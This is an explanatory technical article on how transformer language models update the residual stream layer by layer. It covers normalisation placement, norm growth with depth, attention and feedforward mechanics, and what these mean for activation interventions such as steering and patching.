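# Residual-stream updates in transformer layers and where activation interventions are inserted

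## What a transformer passes from one layer to the next

Nearly all large language models since 2017 build on the transformer, a kind of neural network introduced that year for machine translation. A transformer language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a stack of layers, often several dozen, which run one after another. Each layer passes on one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every fragment of the input. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can read or change those vectors during a run, and a change partway up the stack can alter what the model writes.

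The 2017 transformer had an encoder stack for the source sentence and a decoder stack that produced the translation. Most language models today keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only".

### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because it is small and its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) rounds its vocabulary to 128,000 tokens, and *TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenisers, gives the exact count of 128,256. A token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so a paragraph of 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens.

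The model then looks up each token number in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. In Llama 3 8B, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so the table has about 525 million numbers in all. A token's vector, called its embedding, depends only on the token, so "bank" gets the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The 2017 design also added a second vector at this point to encode the token's position in the sequence. Llama 3 and most of its contemporaries encode position later, inside the attention computation.

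The embeddings go through L decoder layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer has a self-attention sublayer, which brings in information from other token positions, followed by a feedforward sublayer, which works on each position separately. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the vector for the tenth token can depend only on the first ten tokens.

After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies each vector by another large matrix, the unembedding, to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding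 the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, either the most likely one or one sampled at random from it, appends it to the input and repeats the process. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes the same process in five steps, from tokenisation to sampling.

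### The hidden state and its numbering

A hidden state, written h, is the vector that the model holds for one token position at one depth. Its length d, the width of the model, is the same at every depth. The width is 4,096 in Llama 3 8B and 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers.

The numbering starts at the embedding. So h_0 is the embedding, h_1 is the hidden state after the first decoder layer, and h_l is the state after layer l. The last one, h_L, goes to the final normalisation and the unembedding. For one position the whole run looks like this:

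token → h_0 → h_1 → … → h_L → final normalisation → logits → probabilities

A model with 32 layers therefore has 33 hidden states at every token position. These states form a grid, with token positions along one side and depth along the other. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B produces 33,000 hidden states, or about 135 million numbers.

Published work counts layers in different ways, which makes results harder to reproduce. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3.1 8B with 33 layers, evidently counting the embedding as one, while Meta counts 32. Other work excludes the embedding but numbers layers from zero, so "layer 15" produces h_16. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes on transformer notation, gives the embedding index 0, which matches the numbering above.

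The information in the hidden state changes with depth. At h_0, the state for "bank" contains nothing about the surrounding sentence. A few layers later, attention has added information from the neighbouring words, so "bank" has different vectors when it means a river bank and when it means a lender. Braun summarises earlier studies as finding that the early layers hold more grammar and local meaning, while the middle and later layers hold more abstract content that draws on longer stretches of text.

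### Where the addition came from

Each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, a design that comes from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) started from the finding that networks with more layers did worse than shallower ones, although they should do at least as well because the extra layers could simply copy their input. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a plain network of 34 layers misclassified 28.54 per cent of the validation images, against 27.94 per cent for one of 18 layers. The deeper network also had the higher error on its own training data, so overfitting does not explain the result.

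To fix this, He and colleagues had a block of layers compute a correction F(x) to its input x and pass on F(x) + x. The correction is called the "residual" because it is what remains of the desired output once the input is subtracted. A block can easily learn to pass its input on unchanged, since training only has to push F towards zero. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.88 per cent. Adding the shortcuts did not change the number of parameters, so extra capacity cannot explain the gain. He and colleagues later trained networks of 152 layers. Highway networks, which another group developed at about the same time, also had shortcuts, but with gates that could close, whereas the shortcuts of He and colleagues have no gates.

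*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, put a residual connection around every sublayer. The width stays constant because two vectors must have the same length to be added, so the embedding and every sublayer in that model produced vectors of 512 numbers. The model normalised after each addition, which rescaled the running total at every sublayer. Most later designs use pre-norm instead, in which each sublayer gets a normalised copy of the running total and the total itself is not rescaled. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of models from Alibaba, described pre-norm as the most widely used approach and credited it with more stable training. The dense models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) still use it.

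The move matters to anyone who wants to intervene because, in a standard pre-norm model, the vector changes only by addition between the embedding and the final normalisation. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, remarks on how structurally similar the models of 2024 and 2025 remain to GPT-2, from 2019. However, newer designs such as hyper-connections, described in the web primer *skip connections*, carry several interacting vectors per position instead of one.

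### The residual stream

The current terminology comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which named the running total the residual stream and defined it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In a model with 32 layers and two sublayers in each, h_32 is the sum of 65 vectors: one embedding and 64 sublayer outputs.

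Elhage and colleagues say that a layer "reads" from the residual stream and "writes" to it. Reading means multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, which picks out some combinations of its numbers and ignores others. Writing means adding a vector to the hidden state. The stream itself does no computation, and they compare it to a communication channel. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the stream when layer 30 runs, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. One path skips every layer and goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding. It can only supply statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

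A feedforward sublayer typically has four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below therefore outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all of their results have to fit into the same d numbers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of a self-attention sublayer) free up space by subtracting what earlier layers wrote.

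The hidden state is a sum because of the architecture, so this holds for any standard pre-norm model, whatever its size. The clearing of space is less certain, as the paper reports it as an observation and calls it a hint. Most of the paper's detailed analysis concerns toy models with at most two layers, no feedforward sublayers and no normalisation.

If the whole space of hidden states were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but every coordinate would hold a different number. In theory, then, there is no reason to expect coordinate 1,207 of 4,096 to mean anything in particular. Trained models may not fit this theory, and a March 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* discusses evidence that casts doubt on it. Even so, most researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single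 coordinates.

### Directions

A direction in this space is a vector f of length one. Any hidden state is the sum of a part along f and a part at right angles to it. The size of the part along f is the dot product of the hidden state and f, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. Moving a hidden state along f changes this dot product and leaves the part at right angles to f unchanged, although all 4,096 coordinates may change a little.

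The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than the transformer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to 2013 work on word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was close to the vector from "man" to "woman", so adding the second vector to "king" gives approximately "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the idea more generally in terms of features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents. Each feature has its own direction, and the network's internal vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

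There are reasons to expect neural networks to represent features as directions. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, and a single dot product can detect a feature that lies along a direction, so later layers can use it with little computation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) showed in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, together favour this arrangement. The number of features can also exceed the number of dimensions, because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* represented more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them.

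Experiments on trained models give partial support. Lee and colleagues recount one in which researchers studied a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. They fitted linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to recover the board. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. The model had encoded the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by colour, which researchers had tried first. Failing to find a direction is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

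A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from the hidden state, but not whether the model's later layers use it. Finding out requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is almost certainly false, as Braun also concludes. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in some language models. Word-vector arithmetic was also less reliable than its fame suggests. One well-known set of vectors scored 75 per cent on the usual analogy tests but under 30 per cent on a larger one. A direction may also change during a single conversation, as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports.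 Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They propose to test the claim one case at a time, for a stated model, location, feature and dataset.

An activation intervention deliberately changes one or more hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. The simplest kind adds a vector along a chosen direction. The linear representation hypothesis is a good reason to try a direction at a given layer of a given model, but not enough to assume in advance that it will work. The theory of Jiang and colleagues covers only the last hidden state before the unembedding, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

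## The residual update rule across all layers

In a pre-norm model, each decoder layer updates the hidden state in two steps, first adding the output of self-attention and then that of the feedforward sublayer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out this rule for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. With layer l turning h_(l−1) into h_l, it is:

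a_l = Attn(Norm(h_(l−1)))

m_l = MLP(Norm(h_(l−1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is the feedforward sublayer, and Norm is the normalisation. The h_(l−1) in the last line is the original, unnormalised state. Attn also takes in the normalised states of earlier token positions, which the equation omits for brevity. The feedforward sublayer's input already contains a_l, so its output can depend on what attention has just added, whereas m_l can't affect attention until the next layer.

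Applying the rule L times, starting from the embedding, gives the unrolled sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Every term in the sum has a weight of one. The sum can stop at any layer, so h_20 − h_10 is the total that layers 11 to 20 added. A researcher who has stored the hidden states can therefore find a layer's contribution by subtraction, which is how Csordás and colleagues define it.

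The same structure helps training, which passes an error signal (the gradient) backwards from the output to the weights. In a pre-norm model, the derivative of h_l with respect to h_(l−1) is the identity matrix plus a term for the sublayers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes the identity part as a clean path for the gradient, since it lets the gradient travel from the last layer to the first without passing through any normalisation.

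### A model with two dimensions

As a toy example of the update rule, a two-layer model with width 2 and no normalisation processes one token, whose embedding is h_0 = (1, 0).

In layer 1, attention adds (0, 1) and the feedforward sublayer adds (1, 0), so h_1 = (2, 1). In layer 2, attention adds nothing. The feedforward sublayer adds ReLU(x2 − 1) × (3, 0), where x2 is the second coordinate of the state and ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here x2 is 1, so ReLU(0) = 0, the sublayer adds (0, 0), and h_2 = (2, 1). The unrolled sum agrees:

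(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 0) = (2, 1)

The fifth and last term of the sum is zero only because the state that reached the sublayer has x2 = 1, which is exactly the threshold of the sublayer's single neuron. That value of x2 came from attention in layer 1, the second term, so the fifth term depends on the second term.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Real models normalise the state before it enters a sublayer. LayerNorm, the older method, takes the d numbers of one hidden state, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

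LayerNorm(h) = γ · (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + β

The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors of d numbers that act on each coordinate separately. All the gains start at 1 and all the biases at 0 (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026, *KiteNorm*). Most implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator for numerical stability.

RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias. It divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared coordinate:

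RMSNorm(h) = γ · h / rms(h)

For a state of (3, 1, 1, 3) and gains of 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm gives (1, −1, −1, 1). The root mean square is √5 (about 2.24), so RMSNorm gives roughly (1.34, 0.45, 0.45, 1.34). RMSNorm has become a common default. Raschka writes that for large decoder models, controlling the size of the activations without centring them is usually good enough, and the code is simpler.

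Doubling the state to (6, 2, 2, 6) changes neither result. With gains of 1, RMSNorm rescales every hidden state of Llama 3 8B to length 64, the square root of 4,096. A sublayer therefore receives the hidden state's direction but not its original length. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that two states with the same direction but different lengths lead to similar sublayer outputs, but adding the same output changes the direction of the shorter state much more. An offset of fixed size likewise has less effect on a longer state.

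### Where the normalisation goes

Model designers have tried placing the normalisation in several positions. In the table, h is the state before the update and F is either sublayer, except in the last row, which describes a whole layer.

| Arrangement | State after the update | Plain sum of outputs? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(h + F(h)) | No | The 2017 transformer |
| Pre-norm | h + F(Norm(h)) | Yes | Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS 20B |
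| Sandwich norm, or peri-norm | h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Yes | Gemma 2, 3 and 4, GLM-4 9B, Trinity Large |
| Output norm only | h + Norm(F(h)) | Yes | Olmo 2 and 3 |
| Parallel sublayers | h + Attn(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h)) | Yes | Pythia, Phi-2, Command A |

Most of the older entries follow *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026), which sorts 16 open models by type. Raschka covers Gemma 3 and 4, Olmo 3 and Trinity Large.

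Post-norm is the only arrangement in the table for which the unrolled sum does not hold. A post-norm model rescales the embedding 2L times, each time by an amount that depends on the input. The error signal passes through the same rescalings. Trochelmann and colleagues prove that one LayerNorm can multiply the signal by at most its largest absolute gain divided by the standard deviation of the state. If the gains are 1 and the standard deviation is 2, every normalisation at least halves the signal, and the early layers of a deep model may learn very little, a problem that pre-norm avoids.

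Some experimental designs mix pre-norm and post-norm. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* describes Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones, and HybridNorm, which alternates them. In a Mix-LN model, the plain sum would hold only after the last post-norm layer.

Sandwich norm keeps the stream unnormalised but also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it. The sum still holds if a_l and m_l stand for the outputs after this second normalisation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) coined the name peri-norm for this arrangement in *Peri-LN* and say that several open models had adopted it without much explanation.

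Labels for normalisation placement are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues count OLMo 2 as peri-norm, while Raschka calls it a form of post-norm and Srivastava and Kanan classify it as post-norm. A footnote in *LayerRoPE* clarifies that the model normalises the sublayer's output inside the branch and does not normalise the stream. Because "post-norm" can describe models that rescale the stream at every step or never rescale it, anyone planning an intervention should check the equation or the code.

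With parallel sublayers, attention and the feedforward sublayer both take h_(l−1) as input. There is no intermediate state h_(l−1) + a_l, so a_l cannot affect a feedforward sublayer until the next layer. The two sublayers can run at the same time, which makes the model faster at about the same quality.

### The stream gets longer with depth

The length of a hidden state is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In most pre-norm models, it grows from layer to layer, even before training. According to a lemma in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), the expected squared length after layer l of an untrained pre-norm model is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d, where d is the hidden dimension. After 32 layers, the length is about four to seven times √d. In an untrained post-norm model, the expected length is the same at every depth.

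Kim and colleagues measured the variance of the hidden state, which is roughly its squared length divided by its dimension d, in models of 1.5 billion parameters over their first 6.3 billion training tokens. During training, the variance in the pre-norm model went from growing linearly with depth to growing exponentially, while in the post-norm model it stayed roughly constant.

In GPT-2-XL, a pre-norm model with 48 layers, the average length of the residual-stream vector over dozens of prompts grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. This compounds to a factor of about 4.9 over those 36 layers.

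Not all other models follow this curve. The length grows faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small, and it falls over part of the stack in some models from the research group EleutherAI. In GPT-2-XL, the first position holds a start-of-text marker inserted by the software. Unlike the rest, its state grows very quickly in the early layers, so an average that includes it is misleading.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the length grew 4.3-fold over the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2's sandwich norm may explain its smaller increase, although the models differ in many other ways.

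There are theoretical reasons to expect slower growth under sandwich norm. Kim and colleagues argue that if every normalised output has about the same variance and is unrelated to the stream, each sublayer adds a constant amount to the variance, which then grows linearly with depth. They report growth close to this. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a looser limit that needs no such assumption: the size of the state grows at most linearly with depth and its variance at most quadratically. This limit is looser because it allows for outputs that all point the same way. A hundred vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 100 in that case, compared with about 10 if they are at right angles to one another. Pre-norm has no such limit, since nothing restricts the size of a sublayer's output. Even under sandwich norm, the limit depends on the learned gains, and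 Srivastava and Kanan found that the output gains of the feedforward sublayers in Gemma 2 and GLM-4 rise almost steadily with depth.

### Why later outputs have to be larger

Adding a vector at right angles to the residual stream always makes the stream longer. To keep its length constant, sublayers would have to add vectors that point partly against the stream. Figliolia and Millidge consider sublayers unlikely to do this consistently in a space of thousands of dimensions.

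Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, estimate how the residual stream's length grows with depth. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the dot product of any two of these vectors is zero on average, so the expected squared length of the sum is L and its length is about √L. For the next layer to have a comparable influence, for example to overwrite the existing sum, its output would also need a length of about √L.

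Outputs of constant length turn the stream less and less as it grows. Adding a second vector of length 1 at right angles to the first turns the stream by 45 degrees. After 64 such vectors, the stream has a length of about 8, and one more turns it by only 7 degrees. Later sublayers can keep their influence only by producing longer outputs, which make the stream longer still. If each output is a fixed fraction of the stream's current length, the stream grows exponentially.

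The assumption of independent vectors is too simple for a trained model. To lengthen the stream by 4.5 per cent, a layer of GPT-2-XL would have to add a vector about 30 per cent as long as the stream if that vector were perpendicular to it, but only 4.5 per cent as long if it were parallel. The measured outputs are shorter than the perpendicular case requires, so they must point partly along the existing stream.

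Another likely cause is that information is hard to delete from the stream. To remove a vector v, a sublayer would have to add −v, but it receives only a normalised copy of the state, which does not preserve v's original length. It is easier to write new information a few per cent larger than the old, so that the new outweighs the old. The odd behaviour of the first position fits this account. That position has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its state is the same in every text and the model can learn exactly what to subtract.

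In GPT-2-XL, the growth comes at least partly from the weights. The matrices that produce the attention outputs get larger with depth at about the same rate as the outputs. When the feedforward sublayers receive random vectors of a standard size instead of real hidden states, their outputs still grow exponentially between layers 30 and 43. It remains unclear how the parts of a feedforward sublayer combine to produce this growth.

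Most developers use weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and so should discourage such large weights. Csordás and colleagues argue that this penalty stops the outputs of later layers from growing as fast as the stream, and in Llama 3.1 70B they found that the stream grew faster than the sublayer outputs. The gains γ can still increase the outputs, because many training programs exempt them from weight decay. Franke and colleagues think the gains are the likely source of the larger outputs in their own models. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains before the feedforward sublayers rise with depth in Llama 2 7B and several other models. However, they did not find this pattern in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B, and the gains before attention showed no clear trend in any of the pre-norm models, so rising gains cannot fully explain the larger outputs.

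Larger gains also cannot solve the problem for individual tokens. Figliolia and Millidge point out that the stream's length differs from one token to the next, and that normalisation removes this difference before the sublayer runs. A sublayer can scale its output to the average length at its depth, but that output will be too small for tokens with an unusually long stream and too large for those with a short one.

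### Remedies

Some remedies reduce what the sublayers take in or add. In 2019, OpenAI divided the initial output weights of GPT-2 by √(2L), the square root of the number of sublayers. Arcee AI combined a similar idea with sandwich norm in Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model released in January 2026. It set the initial gain of the second normalisation to 1/√L (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). By the square-root argument, the combined length of all the updates is then about the same for any number of layers at the start of training, but the gains can change as the model learns.

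LayerNorm Scaling, a 2025 method, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. The evidence for it is mixed. Trochelmann and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.83 with it, against 20.24 for pre-norm with GPT-2's initial scaling (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not help models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters make better use of their later layers. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gain parameters learned during training largely undo the scaling.

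Other remedies control the length directly. The nGPT architecture normalises the stream after every update and replaces the plain addition with h + α(F − h), where α is a learned step size and F is the normalised sublayer output. Each update then multiplies earlier contributions by 1 − α, so the terms of the unrolled sum no longer have equal weights. Franke and colleagues replace many of nGPT's normalisations with constant factors, and report that their version trains up to 40 per cent faster than a standard GPT design, although each step takes slightly longer (less than 3 per cent). Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's length separately from its direction, and remove the part of each output that is parallel to the stream. Without this change, the stream in their experiments became up to 120 times longer.

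KiteNorm uses post-norm, multiplies each sublayer output by 1/(2L), and adds a penalty to the training objective when the variance of the state before the outer normalisation exceeds 1. Its perplexity was 19.08, compared with 24.81 for plain post-norm and 20.24 for the pre-norm baseline.

Srivastava and Kanan take the opposite view, that growth does no harm if each sublayer can adjust to its depth. Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces each layer's separate gains with shared gains that vary with depth according to a few learned numbers, and applies them to the input and output of every sublayer. With LayerRoPE, the final variance of a pre-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters was four times that of ordinary pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. They estimate that it still reached the loss of ordinary pre-norm with 3.4 times less computation.

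KiteNorm holds the variance down and LayerRoPE lets it rise, yet both beat pre-norm. This makes it doubtful that length itself is the problem. The size of an update relative to the stream seems a more likely cause, and both methods give the model more control over it. Most of these experiments used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

### Hewitt's objection

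The final state is a plain sum, which is why people often call the residual stream linear. John Hewitt's undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this does not justify the common expectation that adding a vector to the stream will have simple results.

Hewitt puts the sublayer outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix H. The hidden state after layer l is then H times a vector of ones, which is a linear operation. (Hewitt's version leaves out the embedding and puts the feedforward sublayer before attention, but the argument does not depend on either.) If someone adds a vector v to the state after an earlier layer q, the sublayers after q receive a different input and produce different outputs, so their columns of H change. The new state after layer l is therefore not, in general, the original state plus v or plus some simple function of v.

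A network with truly linear layers would behave as hoped. Figliolia and Millidge expand a three-layer example in which each layer adds a matrix W times its input:

x_3 = x_0 + W_1x_0 + W_2x_0 + W_3x_0 + W_2W_1x_0 + W_3W_1x_0 + W_3W_2x_0 + W_3W_2W_1x_0

In a linear network with eight matrices, adding v to x_0 changes the output by those matrices applied in turn to v, regardless of x_0. This does not hold in a transformer, mainly because of the nonlinear function in the feedforward sublayer and the division in the normalisation. Attention also brings in information from other positions. The toy model has the same problem. The five terms of its sum are correct for one run, but we cannot use them to work out what the fifth would be if the second were different.

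Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its last state is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the others. If this kind of linearity justified adding vectors to hidden states, it would justify doing so in any neural network.

Elhage and colleagues describe each sublayer as reading from and writing to the residual stream, meaning that it begins and ends with a matrix multiplication. Hewitt argues that this does not make the sublayer linear, because a function that starts with a linear step can still be highly nonlinear as a whole. Hewitt also denies that the feedforward output is a linear combination of its neurons' activations, since a normalisation comes after the last matrix. Models such as Gemma and Olmo have this normalisation, but plain pre-norm models such as Llama 3 normalise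 only before the sublayer. Even there, the main objection still holds, because the activations depend nonlinearly on the hidden state.

In a pre-norm transformer, a vector v added to the residual stream stays there as a separate term and also changes the outputs of later sublayers. In a network without residual connections, the next layer replaces the edited state, so v can affect the output only through that layer's response. The residual connections don't guarantee that v will still matter at the end, because a later sublayer may respond by adding something close to −v or a much larger vector in another direction.

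Hewitt accepts that adding vectors works to some extent in practice and suggests that this may be because of training, since residual connections probably make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information. On that view, experiments have to show that steering is useful, for example by showing that it does better than a well-written prompt.

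## What the self-attention and feedforward sublayers add

The sublayer outputs a_l and m_l come from different computations. Self-attention is the only part of a decoder layer that moves information between token positions, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its description of a six-layer Pythia model. In the formulas below, x_i is the normalised state that a sublayer receives at position i.

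### Self-attention step by step

Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads per layer, and each works with short vectors of 128 numbers. A head first multiplies the state at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i, k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i

To update position i, the head takes the dot product of q_i with the key of every position j up to and including i, and divides it by √128 to keep the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, turns the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers:

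r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

output at position i = W_O r_i

Suppose a head is updating the third token and the scores for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum r_3 is (0.76, 0.33).

These formulas do not depend on word order. Pythia and Llama models add position information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key, but not in the values, by an angle that grows with the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them as well as on their content.

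Textbooks usually describe attention output as joining the r vectors of all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's r vector by its own block of that matrix and adding the results. So a_l in Llama 3 8B is a sum of 32 vectors, one per head, each a weighted sum over token positions. In a model with sandwich norm, the second normalisation rescales all the heads' contributions together.

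In some models, attention heads share keys and values. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B with 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values per layer. Seven query heads therefore share each set, which saves memory during generation.

### The query-key and value-output parts

Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices out to show what each pair does. Leaving aside the scaling and the rotation, the score between positions i and j is

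x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

and the vector that position j contributes to position i is

A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K determines which positions an attention head attends to, and the value-output product W_O W_V determines what the head copies from them. Two heads with identical attention weights could therefore copy different information.

If the attention weights A_ij are held fixed, the output of self-attention is a linear function of the states at the source positions. Hewitt's objection that later sublayers respond nonlinearly to a change in the residual stream therefore applies to attention through these weights and the normalisation before them.

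In a model with one attention layer and no feedforward sublayer, the weights can be multiplied into two tables for each attention head, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first shows how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token, and the second shows how much an attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as a store of patterns of the form "A … B C", in which a head at token B attends back to A and makes C more likely. Deeper models are harder to tabulate because the inputs to their later heads already mix information from many tokens.

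W_O W_V is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but everything it copies passes through a 128-dimensional vector. A head can therefore write only within a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, and different heads can use different subspaces. The 2024 paper *Talking Heads* traced one such subspace in GPT-2, which has three dimensions and encodes an item's place in a list. The model had trouble copying the right item when this subspace had to encode many items. Interventions based on the mechanism often improved accuracy on a synthetic list task by more than 20 per cent.

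Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested which part of attention matters when a model assembles a word from pieces. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token into two pieces, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They compared the late hidden state at the second piece with the state for the intact word. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

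Next they used activation patching, copying single vectors from the successful run into the failed one, and measured whether the state moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53 per cent of the gap on average over 6,409 such pairs. Copying the outputs of just three of the 32 heads closed 39 per cent. Almost all of the effect came from the values at the first piece, while copying queries, keys or attention weights made a negligible difference. The heads evidently attend to the first piece in both runs but copy different information from it.

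### The feedforward sublayer step by step

Llama, Qwen and many other current models use a gated feedforward sublayer. For one position with normalised state x, its output is:

m = W_d (φ(W_g x) × W_u x)

In Llama 3 8B, the gate projection W_g and the up projection W_u each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336. The function φ is SiLU, z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The sign × denotes elementwise multiplication. The down projection W_d then brings the result back to 4,096 numbers. These three matrices hold about 176 million weights per layer, compared with about 42 million for attention.

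The same calculation is easier to interpret one neuron at a time. Let g_n and u_n be the n-th rows of W_g and W_u, and w_n the n-th column of W_d. Then:

m = Σ_n φ(g_n · x) (u_n · x) w_n

Each neuron measures the state x along two directions, g and u, applies φ to the first result and multiplies it by the second. It then adds that multiple of its fixed vector w_n to the stream. Suppose a neuron has g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and w_n = (0, 3). For x = (2, 1), it adds φ(2) × 1 × (0, 3), or about (0, 5.3). For x = (−2, 1), φ(−2) is small, so it adds only about (0, −0.7). For x = (2, −1), it adds about (0, −5.3). A gated neuron can therefore subtract its vector as strongly as it adds it, unlike a ReLU neuron, which can only add it.

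In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feedforward neurons work like stored memories. A neuron's input weights are a "key" that matches some pattern in the state, and its output vector is the "value" that it adds when the pattern is present. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) In 2022, they interpreted the added vectors as making particular concepts in the vocabulary more likely. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) also draw on this interpretation in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*. By construction, m is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but this does not guarantee that each neuron detects something a person would recognise.

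Busigin and Pinter tested how the feedforward sublayer uses attention's output. In a second set of pairs, both words began with the same piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both split after "fo". The second layer's attention outputs were nearly identical for the two words, and copying them closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feedforward output closed 53 per cent. So attention carried a signal from the first piece, and the feedforward sublayer combined it with the second. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models they tested, although their method only works for words that also exist as a single token.

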